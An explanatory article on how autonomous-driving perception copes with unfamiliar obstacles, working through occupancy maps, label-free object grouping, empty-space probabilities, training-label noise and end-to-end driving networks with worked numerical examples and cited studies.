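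In a distributed representation, an object is a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit helps represent many objects. Similar objects have similar patterns, so what a network learns about one carries over to the others. Hinton and colleagues compare this to a person who learns that chimpanzees like onions and then thinks it more likely that gorillas do too.

A toy example shows why this could help with a trailer. Suppose a network describes everything ahead with four values between 0 and 1, including "solid" and "in my path." It applies the label "vehicle" only if the four values average at least 0.75, because it learned the label from the rears of vehicles, which score highly on all four. The car brakes if "solid" multiplied by "in my path" exceeds 0.5.

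| Object | Large | Solid | In my path | Rear lights | Average | Solid × in my path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck from behind | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Car from behind | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Trailer from the side | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Overhead sign | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.43 | 0.09 |

The side of the trailer has no rear lights, so it does not get the vehicle label. But like the vehicles, it is large, solid and in the car's path, so the car brakes for it. The car drives on under the sign, which is not in its path.

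This is a reason for hope, but it doesn't prove that such a system is robust, because the network also has to learn the four values from examples. If the trailer blends into a bright sky, "solid" might drop to 0.2 and the product to 0.16. If the network learned to recognize "in my path" from the dark line where tyres meet the road, a trailer body more than a metre up might get 0.3, for a product of 0.27. The car would drive on in both cases. (Units in real networks rarely have such tidy meanings, which makes these failures harder to predict.)

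There is also direct evidence against expecting too much from distributed representations. Neural-network detectors and classifiers already use them in their inner layers and convert them into a local representation only at the end. The classifier that mislabeled most vehicles in random poses had such layers. If the inner pattern for a tipped-over bus is already close to the pattern for something else, removing the final label doesn't make the two easier to tell apart.

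### Least commitment

David Marr, who studied vision in people and machines, described a related idea called the principle of least commitment, which is to avoid doing anything that may later have to be undone. It is one of four principles for designing complex systems that process symbols in *Early Processing of Visual Information* (Marr, 2004), a paper from the 1970s that a library later put online.

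Uber's software in Tempe assigned a label early, and each time it changed the label, it could no longer use the pedestrian's earlier positions. A system that followed Marr's principle would have recorded an object of a certain size moving to the right at walking pace, and would not have had to revise that description later.

The principle is about when a system should decide, and the system must still decide in time to act. A car 40 metres from an obstacle has to decide whether to brake, even with incomplete information. Marr's paper also recommends giving things explicit names so that later steps can refer to them. The name can simply be "object 17", which lets the software follow an object over time without assigning it a category.

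### One cell, three readings

Alberto Elfes described the standard method for building an occupancy map in 1989, for robots that measured distance with sonar. For each cell of the grid, the map stores the log-odds that something fills it, because this turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds from the reading − log-odds of the prior

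The prior is the probability before any reading. If it is 0.5, its log-odds are zero and the last term disappears. In the following example, two readings are evidence that a cell is filled, and a third is weak evidence that it is empty.

| Reading | Probability from this reading alone | Log-odds added | Total log-odds | Probability that the cell is filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | +0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
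| 2 | 0.8 | +1.39 | 2.23 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.41 | 1.83 | 0.86 |

An occupancy map estimates the probability that each cell is occupied, without identifying what occupies it. A reading that suggests the cell is empty lowers this probability slightly but does not erase earlier evidence that it is occupied. A cell that no sensor has measured stays at 0.5, so the map also distinguishes "probably empty" from "unknown", which a list of detected objects does not.

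As with the repeated camera frames in the previous section, the sum is valid only if the readings have independent errors. The method also assumes that nothing moves. If a cell has produced 20 readings of 0.4 while the road was clear, its total is −8.1. When a truck enters the cell, it takes six readings of 0.8 to bring the total above zero. At ten readings per second, that takes 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 74 mph travels 20 metres. Engineers can stop the total from falling below −2, so that two readings are enough, but the map then also reacts faster to noise.

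### Occupancy from cameras

Elfes's method needs a sensor that measures distance. Newer networks estimate occupancy from camera images and can handle moving objects. In 2022, Tesla presented what it called an occupancy network, which combined images from the car's cameras and predicted which parts of the surrounding space were filled and how they were moving. The presentation relied on demonstrations, which show that the approach can work but not how often it misses something.

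The public benchmark *Occ3D* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) divides the space around a car into small cubes called voxels and labels each one free, occupied or unobserved. Each occupied voxel also has a category, which is "general object" for anything outside the usual categories, such as a trash can. A network can therefore mark a voxel as occupied even when it has no specific category for the object there.

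Nobody can mark distances accurately on a photograph, so Tian and colleagues made the correct answers from lidar. They combined points from many moments, filled holes in the surfaces, and traced each laser pulse from the sensor. They labeled voxels that reflected a pulse as occupied, voxels that a pulse passed through as free, and the rest as unobserved. Most of the networks they tested had only camera images.

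Their own camera network had the best average score on the nuScenes driving data. Its overlap with the correct voxels was 42.2% for cars, 31.1% for trucks and 23.0% for trailers, but only 8.1% for "others", the category for unusual objects. That last score doesn't show how many unusual objects the network missed, even though it looks like the closed-set problem, because the network was also penalized for correctly marking a voxel as filled but labelling it "barrier". A car would brake for either label.

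*VoxDet* (Li, Yu and Alahi, 2025) notes that existing methods treat occupancy prediction as a labeling task, in which the network classifies each voxel separately and "empty" is one of the classes. The network can therefore label a voxel "empty" even when the filled categories together are more likely, just as it could label the dumpster in the first section as background. The software can avoid this by adding up the probabilities of the filled categories before deciding whether the voxel is empty.

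Li, Yu and Alahi add that classifying voxels separately leaves objects incomplete or merged with their neighbours. Their network also estimates how far each voxel is from the edges of its object in six directions, and uses these distances to classify the object's voxels together.

### A truck or a sign

An occupancy map can show whether a car fits under an object, which a simple radar could not do at Williston. In the earlier radar example, the lower edge of the trailer is 1.1 metres above the road and that of the sign is 5.2 metres. The trailer fills part of the space that a car 1.5 metres tall needs, but the sign does not, so the planner can brake for the trailer and drive under the sign without a label for either.

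The margin is much smaller for the trailer than for the sign. The trailer's body overlaps the car's height by 0.4 metres, which is one voxel in the benchmark by Tian and colleagues. If the map places the trailer's lower edge half a metre too high, the car appears to fit underneath. Designers can require more clearance, such as 2.5 metres, which the sign would still easily provide. But the car would then not enter a garage with 2.1 metres of headroom, so the requirement has to depend on speed or place.

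Errors in slope matter too. If the map misses a 1.2-degree change in gradient, about the slope of the road at Williston, heights 100 metres away can be wrong by 2.1 metres. The map could then place the trailer's lower edge at 3.2 metres, and the planner would treat the trailer as a low bridge. The software therefore has to estimate the road's height at the obstacle instead of assuming that the road continues in a straight line from the car's wheels.

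### Where position is not enough

The nuScenes grid that Tian and colleagues used ends 40 metres from the car. A car braking gently at 3 metres per second squared can stop within that distance only from 35 mph or less, and the Tesla at Williston needed about 110 metres at its cruise control's maximum braking. The benchmark sets the 40-metre limit, and engineers can build larger grids. But at 100 metres, a 0.4-metre voxel spans less than a quarter of a degree, so small errors in estimating distance or angle from camera images put an object in the wrong voxel.

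Thin objects are hard to detect at any range. A chain 2 centimetres thick covers 5% of the face of a 40-centimetre voxel, so most laser pulses pass through it. One step in building the benchmark could also remove a chain from the data. To correct shapes that had come out too large, Tian and colleagues followed the line from each camera pixel into the scene and marked voxels as free until they reached one whose category matched the pixel's. If a pixel on the chain were labelled "road", this step would clear the chain's voxels. A network trained on the result would learn to mark chains, which Waymo's cars have hit, as free space.

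Occupancy maps also represent unfamiliar moving objects poorly. Tian and colleagues line up a moving car's points from different moments by using the box that people drew around it. A running animal may have no box, in which case its points smear into a trail.

An occupancy map can handle glare and fog properly if it marks the obscured space as unobserved and the planner does not treat unobserved space as free. But a camera network outputs a value for every voxel, even from a washed-out image, and nothing guarantees that it won't mark obscured voxels as free.

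An occupancy map also doesn't distinguish harmful matter from harmless matter. Steam from a manhole reflects laser light, and a drifting plastic bag fills several voxels, so a car that brakes for every filled voxel would brake for both. Knowing what the object is helps, but a top-ranked label with a score of 0.6 is far too uncertain to justify driving on. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the software should ignore a filled voxel only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the contents are harmless.

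Taha and colleagues tested a detector that predicts whether an object is harmful instead of naming it. They defined a danger zone ahead of the car and trained the detector to classify an object as harmful if enough of its base lay inside the zone. The detector received camera and lidar data and the car's speed and steering angle, but not the zone. In a simulator, its average precision was 0.79 for harmful objects of familiar kinds. For 11 kinds absent from its training data, such as hay bales and mailboxes, it fell to between 0.65 and 0.71, depending on how they counted false detections.

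This is a fairly small loss for completely new objects. But "harmful" here means only "in the way", so the system would class a shopping bag in the zone as harmful and brake for it. The zone's length is a fixed minimum plus two metres for each metre per second of speed, while stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At 74 mph the variable part is 66 metres, and stopping within that distance requires decelerating at over 8 metres per second squared. Taha and colleagues present the zone as a simplified first step.

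### Grouping objects without naming them

A planner usually needs objects as well as filled cells, because a cell doesn't have a speed or a likely path. Software therefore has to group the points that belong to the same object. Researchers from Uber's self-driving division and the University of Toronto published a method for doing this in October 2019, about a year and a half after the Tempe crash.

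Wong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network on lidar data with four labeled categories: vehicle, pedestrian, motorbike and road. The network gives every lidar point a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training pushes points on the same object towards similar embeddings. The software first assigns points to known objects and surfaces where the embeddings fit. It then groups the leftover points into unknown objects using a distance that combines position and embedding:

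distance² = β × (distance in space)² + (1 − β) × (distance between embeddings)²

Suppose β is 0.5 and a pedestrian is standing beside a dumpster. A point on the pedestrian is 0.4 metres from a point on the dumpster, but their embeddings differ by 2, so the combined squared distance is 0.08 + 2, or 2.08. Two points on the dumpster are a metre apart, but their embeddings differ by only 0.2, so theirs is 0.5 + 0.02, or 0.52. The software groups the two dumpster points and keeps the pedestrian separate, although the pedestrian point is closer in space to the dumpster point than the two dumpster points are to each other.

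The method found 71.3% of the 10,127 unknown objects that people had marked by hand in the test recordings. An object counted as found if the method's group of points overlapped the hand-marked one by more than half. The method also found 66.5% of a separate collection of 289 rare objects, including forklifts, tractors and horses. A car can tolerate errors like the one the method made with a construction vehicle, which it classified as unknown but outlined correctly.

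These figures measure only misses. Wong and colleagues did not measure false detections because people had marked only removable objects, so a correctly outlined flag on a building would have looked like an error. The results therefore don't show how often a car using this method would brake for something harmless, such as a bush. The main set of unknown objects may also have been partly familiar to the network, because the training data included unlabeled points and the network learned that they belonged to no known object.

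In the most informative experiment, Wong and colleagues used the correct labels to remove all the known objects and then grouped the remaining points in several ways.

| Information used to group points | Unknown objects found |
|---|---|
| Features for telling categories apart | 18.9% |
| Position | 63.9% |
| Embeddings | 75.8% |
| Predicted centre of the object | 78.6% |
| Embeddings and position | 79.6% |

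The features in the first row were also distributed patterns of numbers, but they were trained to name objects, which doesn't require a network to separate one unknown object from another beside it. Position alone did more than three times as well. Whether a learned representation helps with unfamiliar objects therefore depends heavily on what it was trained to do.

Later work has tried to depend less on known objects. *ElC-OIS* (2023) warns that a model that learns what counts as an object may fit its training objects too closely, and groups unknown lidar points by clustering instead. *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2025) looks for unknown objects where an evidential network's uncertainty is high, and trains the network to separate the uncertainty of known objects from that of unknown ones. The method consistently did better than earlier methods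 of its kind, though the meaning of evidential uncertainty is still disputed.

### The probability that a space is empty

Grouping shows what is there, but the planner also needs information about how safe the gaps are. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) points out that an ordinary detector gives no probability for the area outside the boxes it reports.

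A network that labels every pixel can be used to estimate the probability that a whole region is road, by multiplying the probabilities for each pixel. This treats the pixels as independent, which they are not. If a region has 1,000 pixels and each is 99.9% likely to be road, the product is only 37%, even if the region is plainly clear.

Riedlinger and colleagues instead trained a network to estimate the density of objects across the image. Adding up the density in a region gives the expected number of object centres there, and a standard formula for random counts, the Poisson distribution, gives the chance that there are none:

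probability of no object centre = e^(−expected number of centres)

With an expected number of 0.01, the probability is 99%. They also calculated a stricter probability, that no object's box touches the region. The table gives the calibration errors of three network designs on random 1,000-pixel regions of German street images.

| Network design | Multiplied pixel labels | Density model, no centre in the region | Density model, no box touches the region |
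|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 0.2245 | 0.0029 | 0.0842 |
| HRNet | 0.1443 | 0.0019 | 0.1050 |
| SegFormer | 0.0593 | 0.0018 | 0.0737 |

The comparison is better controlled than most because each row uses the same basic network design and the same images. However, the strong results in the third column are on an easy test. Riedlinger and colleagues report an error of 0.9915 for two ordinary detectors with regions of this size, which is possible only if at least 99% of the regions were empty and the detectors gave them almost no chance of being empty. A program that always output a 99% chance of a region being empty would therefore have had an error of at most about 0.01.

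The condition that a region contains no object centre is also wrong for a car, because the middle of a long trailer may be several metres to the side while its end blocks the lane. The stricter condition covers this case, but the density model's advantage is smaller under it. With SegFormer, the density model's error is slightly higher than that of the multiplied pixel labels, although the two columns use different definitions of a clear region.

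The density model was also somewhat worse at finding objects, with an average precision of 49% to 55%, compared with 59% for Faster R-CNN. "Empty" means empty of people and vehicles, the objects in the training data, so a region with a dumpster in it counts as empty. The network's probability for each region therefore still depends on the list of labels, even though the network doesn't name the objects in the region.

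### Wrong labels in the training data

If occupancy predictions depend less on names, they should stay accurate even when many names in the training data are wrong. In *Can we Trust Unreliable Voxels?*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly changing the categories of a chosen share of filled voxels, training a camera network on the result, and measuring the percentage of overlap between its output and clean data.

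| Share of filled voxels with a wrong label | Filled space, any category | Average over categories | Car | Person | Bicyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.4 | 13.9 | 28.5 | 5.9 | 13.2 |
| 50% | 36.0 | 12.5 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 70% | 33.4 | 10.7 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 90% | 21.2 | 6.4 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When half the labels were wrong, the network could no longer recognize people or bicyclists, but its overall map of filled space was almost as good as before. Li, Peng and colleagues conclude that wrong labels impair the network's ability to name objects before its ability to map their shapes. They also developed a training method that considers several possible labels for each voxel, which kept the score for filled space at 35.0% even when 90% of the labels were wrong. In one failure, the method labeled a distant car as vegetation, which is much safer than marking the space as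 empty.

The design of the test partly explains the result. A changed voxel received one of 19 other categories, only one of which was "empty". With 50% noise, only 2.6% of filled voxels became empty in the training data, so nearly all of them were still marked as filled. The test shows that a network can learn shapes from data with many wrong category labels, but it provides little evidence about data in which the shapes are wrong.

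The score for filled space also depends mostly on large things such as roads, buildings and vegetation. People fill so few voxels that they could all be missing from the map with little effect on the score. The scores don't measure whether the lost pedestrians' voxels were still marked as filled under another label, which is the information a car would need.

Networks can also learn shapes with fewer labels. *LegoOcc++* (2026) trains on indoor scenes in which each voxel is marked only as filled or empty. For driving scenes it uses no occupancy labels, and learns shapes by checking whether its three-dimensional model reproduces the images from neighbouring moments. An unfamiliar object contributes to training like any other, because the model has to reproduce it in the right place in those images. The names come from a separate network that matches image regions to words.

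### End-to-end driving networks

An end-to-end driving network learns the whole process of turning sensor data into a planned path. Its planner receives learned features instead of a detector's output. These features may contain thousands of values for each part of the scene, and no step reduces them to a label.

Training usually starts from recordings of human driving. The network plans a path, and the training software adjusts every layer, including those that process the images, to bring that path closer to the one the human took. If the network plans to drive through a trailer that the human stopped for, the correction directly changes the image features. A separately trained detector gets no correction for planning errors. Its training may penalize mistaking a truck for a bus as much as mistaking it for empty road, although only the second error is dangerous.

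But the correction happens only if the recordings contain such cases. If they include a million overhead signs and no crossing trailers, the network can give both the same features without any penalty, and every planner that receives those features will respond to both objects in the same way. The end-to-end network then fails because it has already discarded the difference between the objects, whereas a label-based system fails because it assigned the wrong label.

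Training a network to imitate human drivers adds another problem, because the network can learn to average their paths. Suppose a mattress is lying in the road, and half the drivers in the recordings pass 1.5 metres to its left and half pass 1.5 metres to its right. If training minimizes the average squared distance from the human path, going left gives an error of 0 half the time and 9 the other half, for an average of 4.5. Driving straight over the mattress always gives an error of 2.25, so the network learns to do that. Designers avoid this by having the network output several paths, each with a probability. This is again a graded output, applied to the car's path instead of the object's name.

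### Evidence on end-to-end driving

To test whether removing the labels helps, researchers would have to train two systems on the same recordings, with the same sensors and similar networks, and let only one pass features to the planner without forcing a label onto each object. They would then test both on obstacles absent from the training recordings and count collisions and needless stops.

None of the 2025 and 2026 studies above does this. Riedlinger and colleagues kept the network design fixed but measured probabilities for patches of an image. Li, Peng and colleagues evaluated maps. Taha and colleagues trained their detector for a driving-related purpose but did not use it to drive a car. The experiment by Wong and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the representation, but it measured grouping. Together, the studies make it plausible that a car could respond to more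 unfamiliar objects if it relied less on names, but they don't show how many crashes this would prevent.

Crash data from the road can't isolate the effect of end-to-end software. Tesla has described Full Self-Driving as end-to-end since 2024, but its cars also differ from other companies' cars in their sensors, training data and human supervision, any of which could cause a difference in crashes. Comparing older and newer Tesla software would have similar problems, because the company changes many things between versions.

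A common way of testing these networks can also reward the wrong behaviour. In an open-loop test, the network plans a path for each recorded scene and the score is its average distance from the human path. The network never controls the car, so it doesn't face the results of its own mistakes. Suppose that one network never brakes for obstacles and another always does:

| Network | Error in 999 ordinary scenes | Error in one scene with an obstacle | Average error |
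|---|---|---|---|
| Never brakes for obstacles | 0.2 m | 20 m | 0.22 m |
| Always brakes for obstacles | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.30 m |

The network that would crash gets the better score. Closed-loop tests, in which the network drives in a simulator, would reveal the crash, but only if the simulator includes the obstacle that causes it.

### Inspection and mixed designs

Removing labels also removes a record that people can read. The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash in detail because Uber's software had logged its labels and predicted paths. A log of several thousand feature values would have been much harder to interpret.

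Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read properties such as "pedestrian" or "solid" from a network's features. If the probe succeeds, the information was present in the features, but the planner may not have used it. After a crash, investigators would also need to know whether the planner used it. They could test this by changing the features that encode "solid" and checking whether the planned path changes, but they would need the original software and the manufacturer's cooperation.

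Many end-to-end research systems still output detected objects, lanes and occupancy, and use labeled data to learn to do so. UniAD, a widely used design from 2023, links modules for these tasks in a chain and trains them together for planning. The labels help guide the network when there are few recordings of emergencies, and they give engineers something to inspect. But they also reintroduce the closed set of categories, which influences what the features preserve.

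A mixed design can keep object labels but limit how they affect driving. The car checks every planned path against the occupancy map and by default brakes for any filled cell in the way, whatever its label. Labels add information that position can't provide, such as that a small object at the kerb is a child who may step out. Weak evidence for a label can be enough to make the car more cautious, but only very strong evidence can make it ignore something solid. Such a system would still have missed a trailer that none of its sensors registered, and it would brake for some plastic bags.
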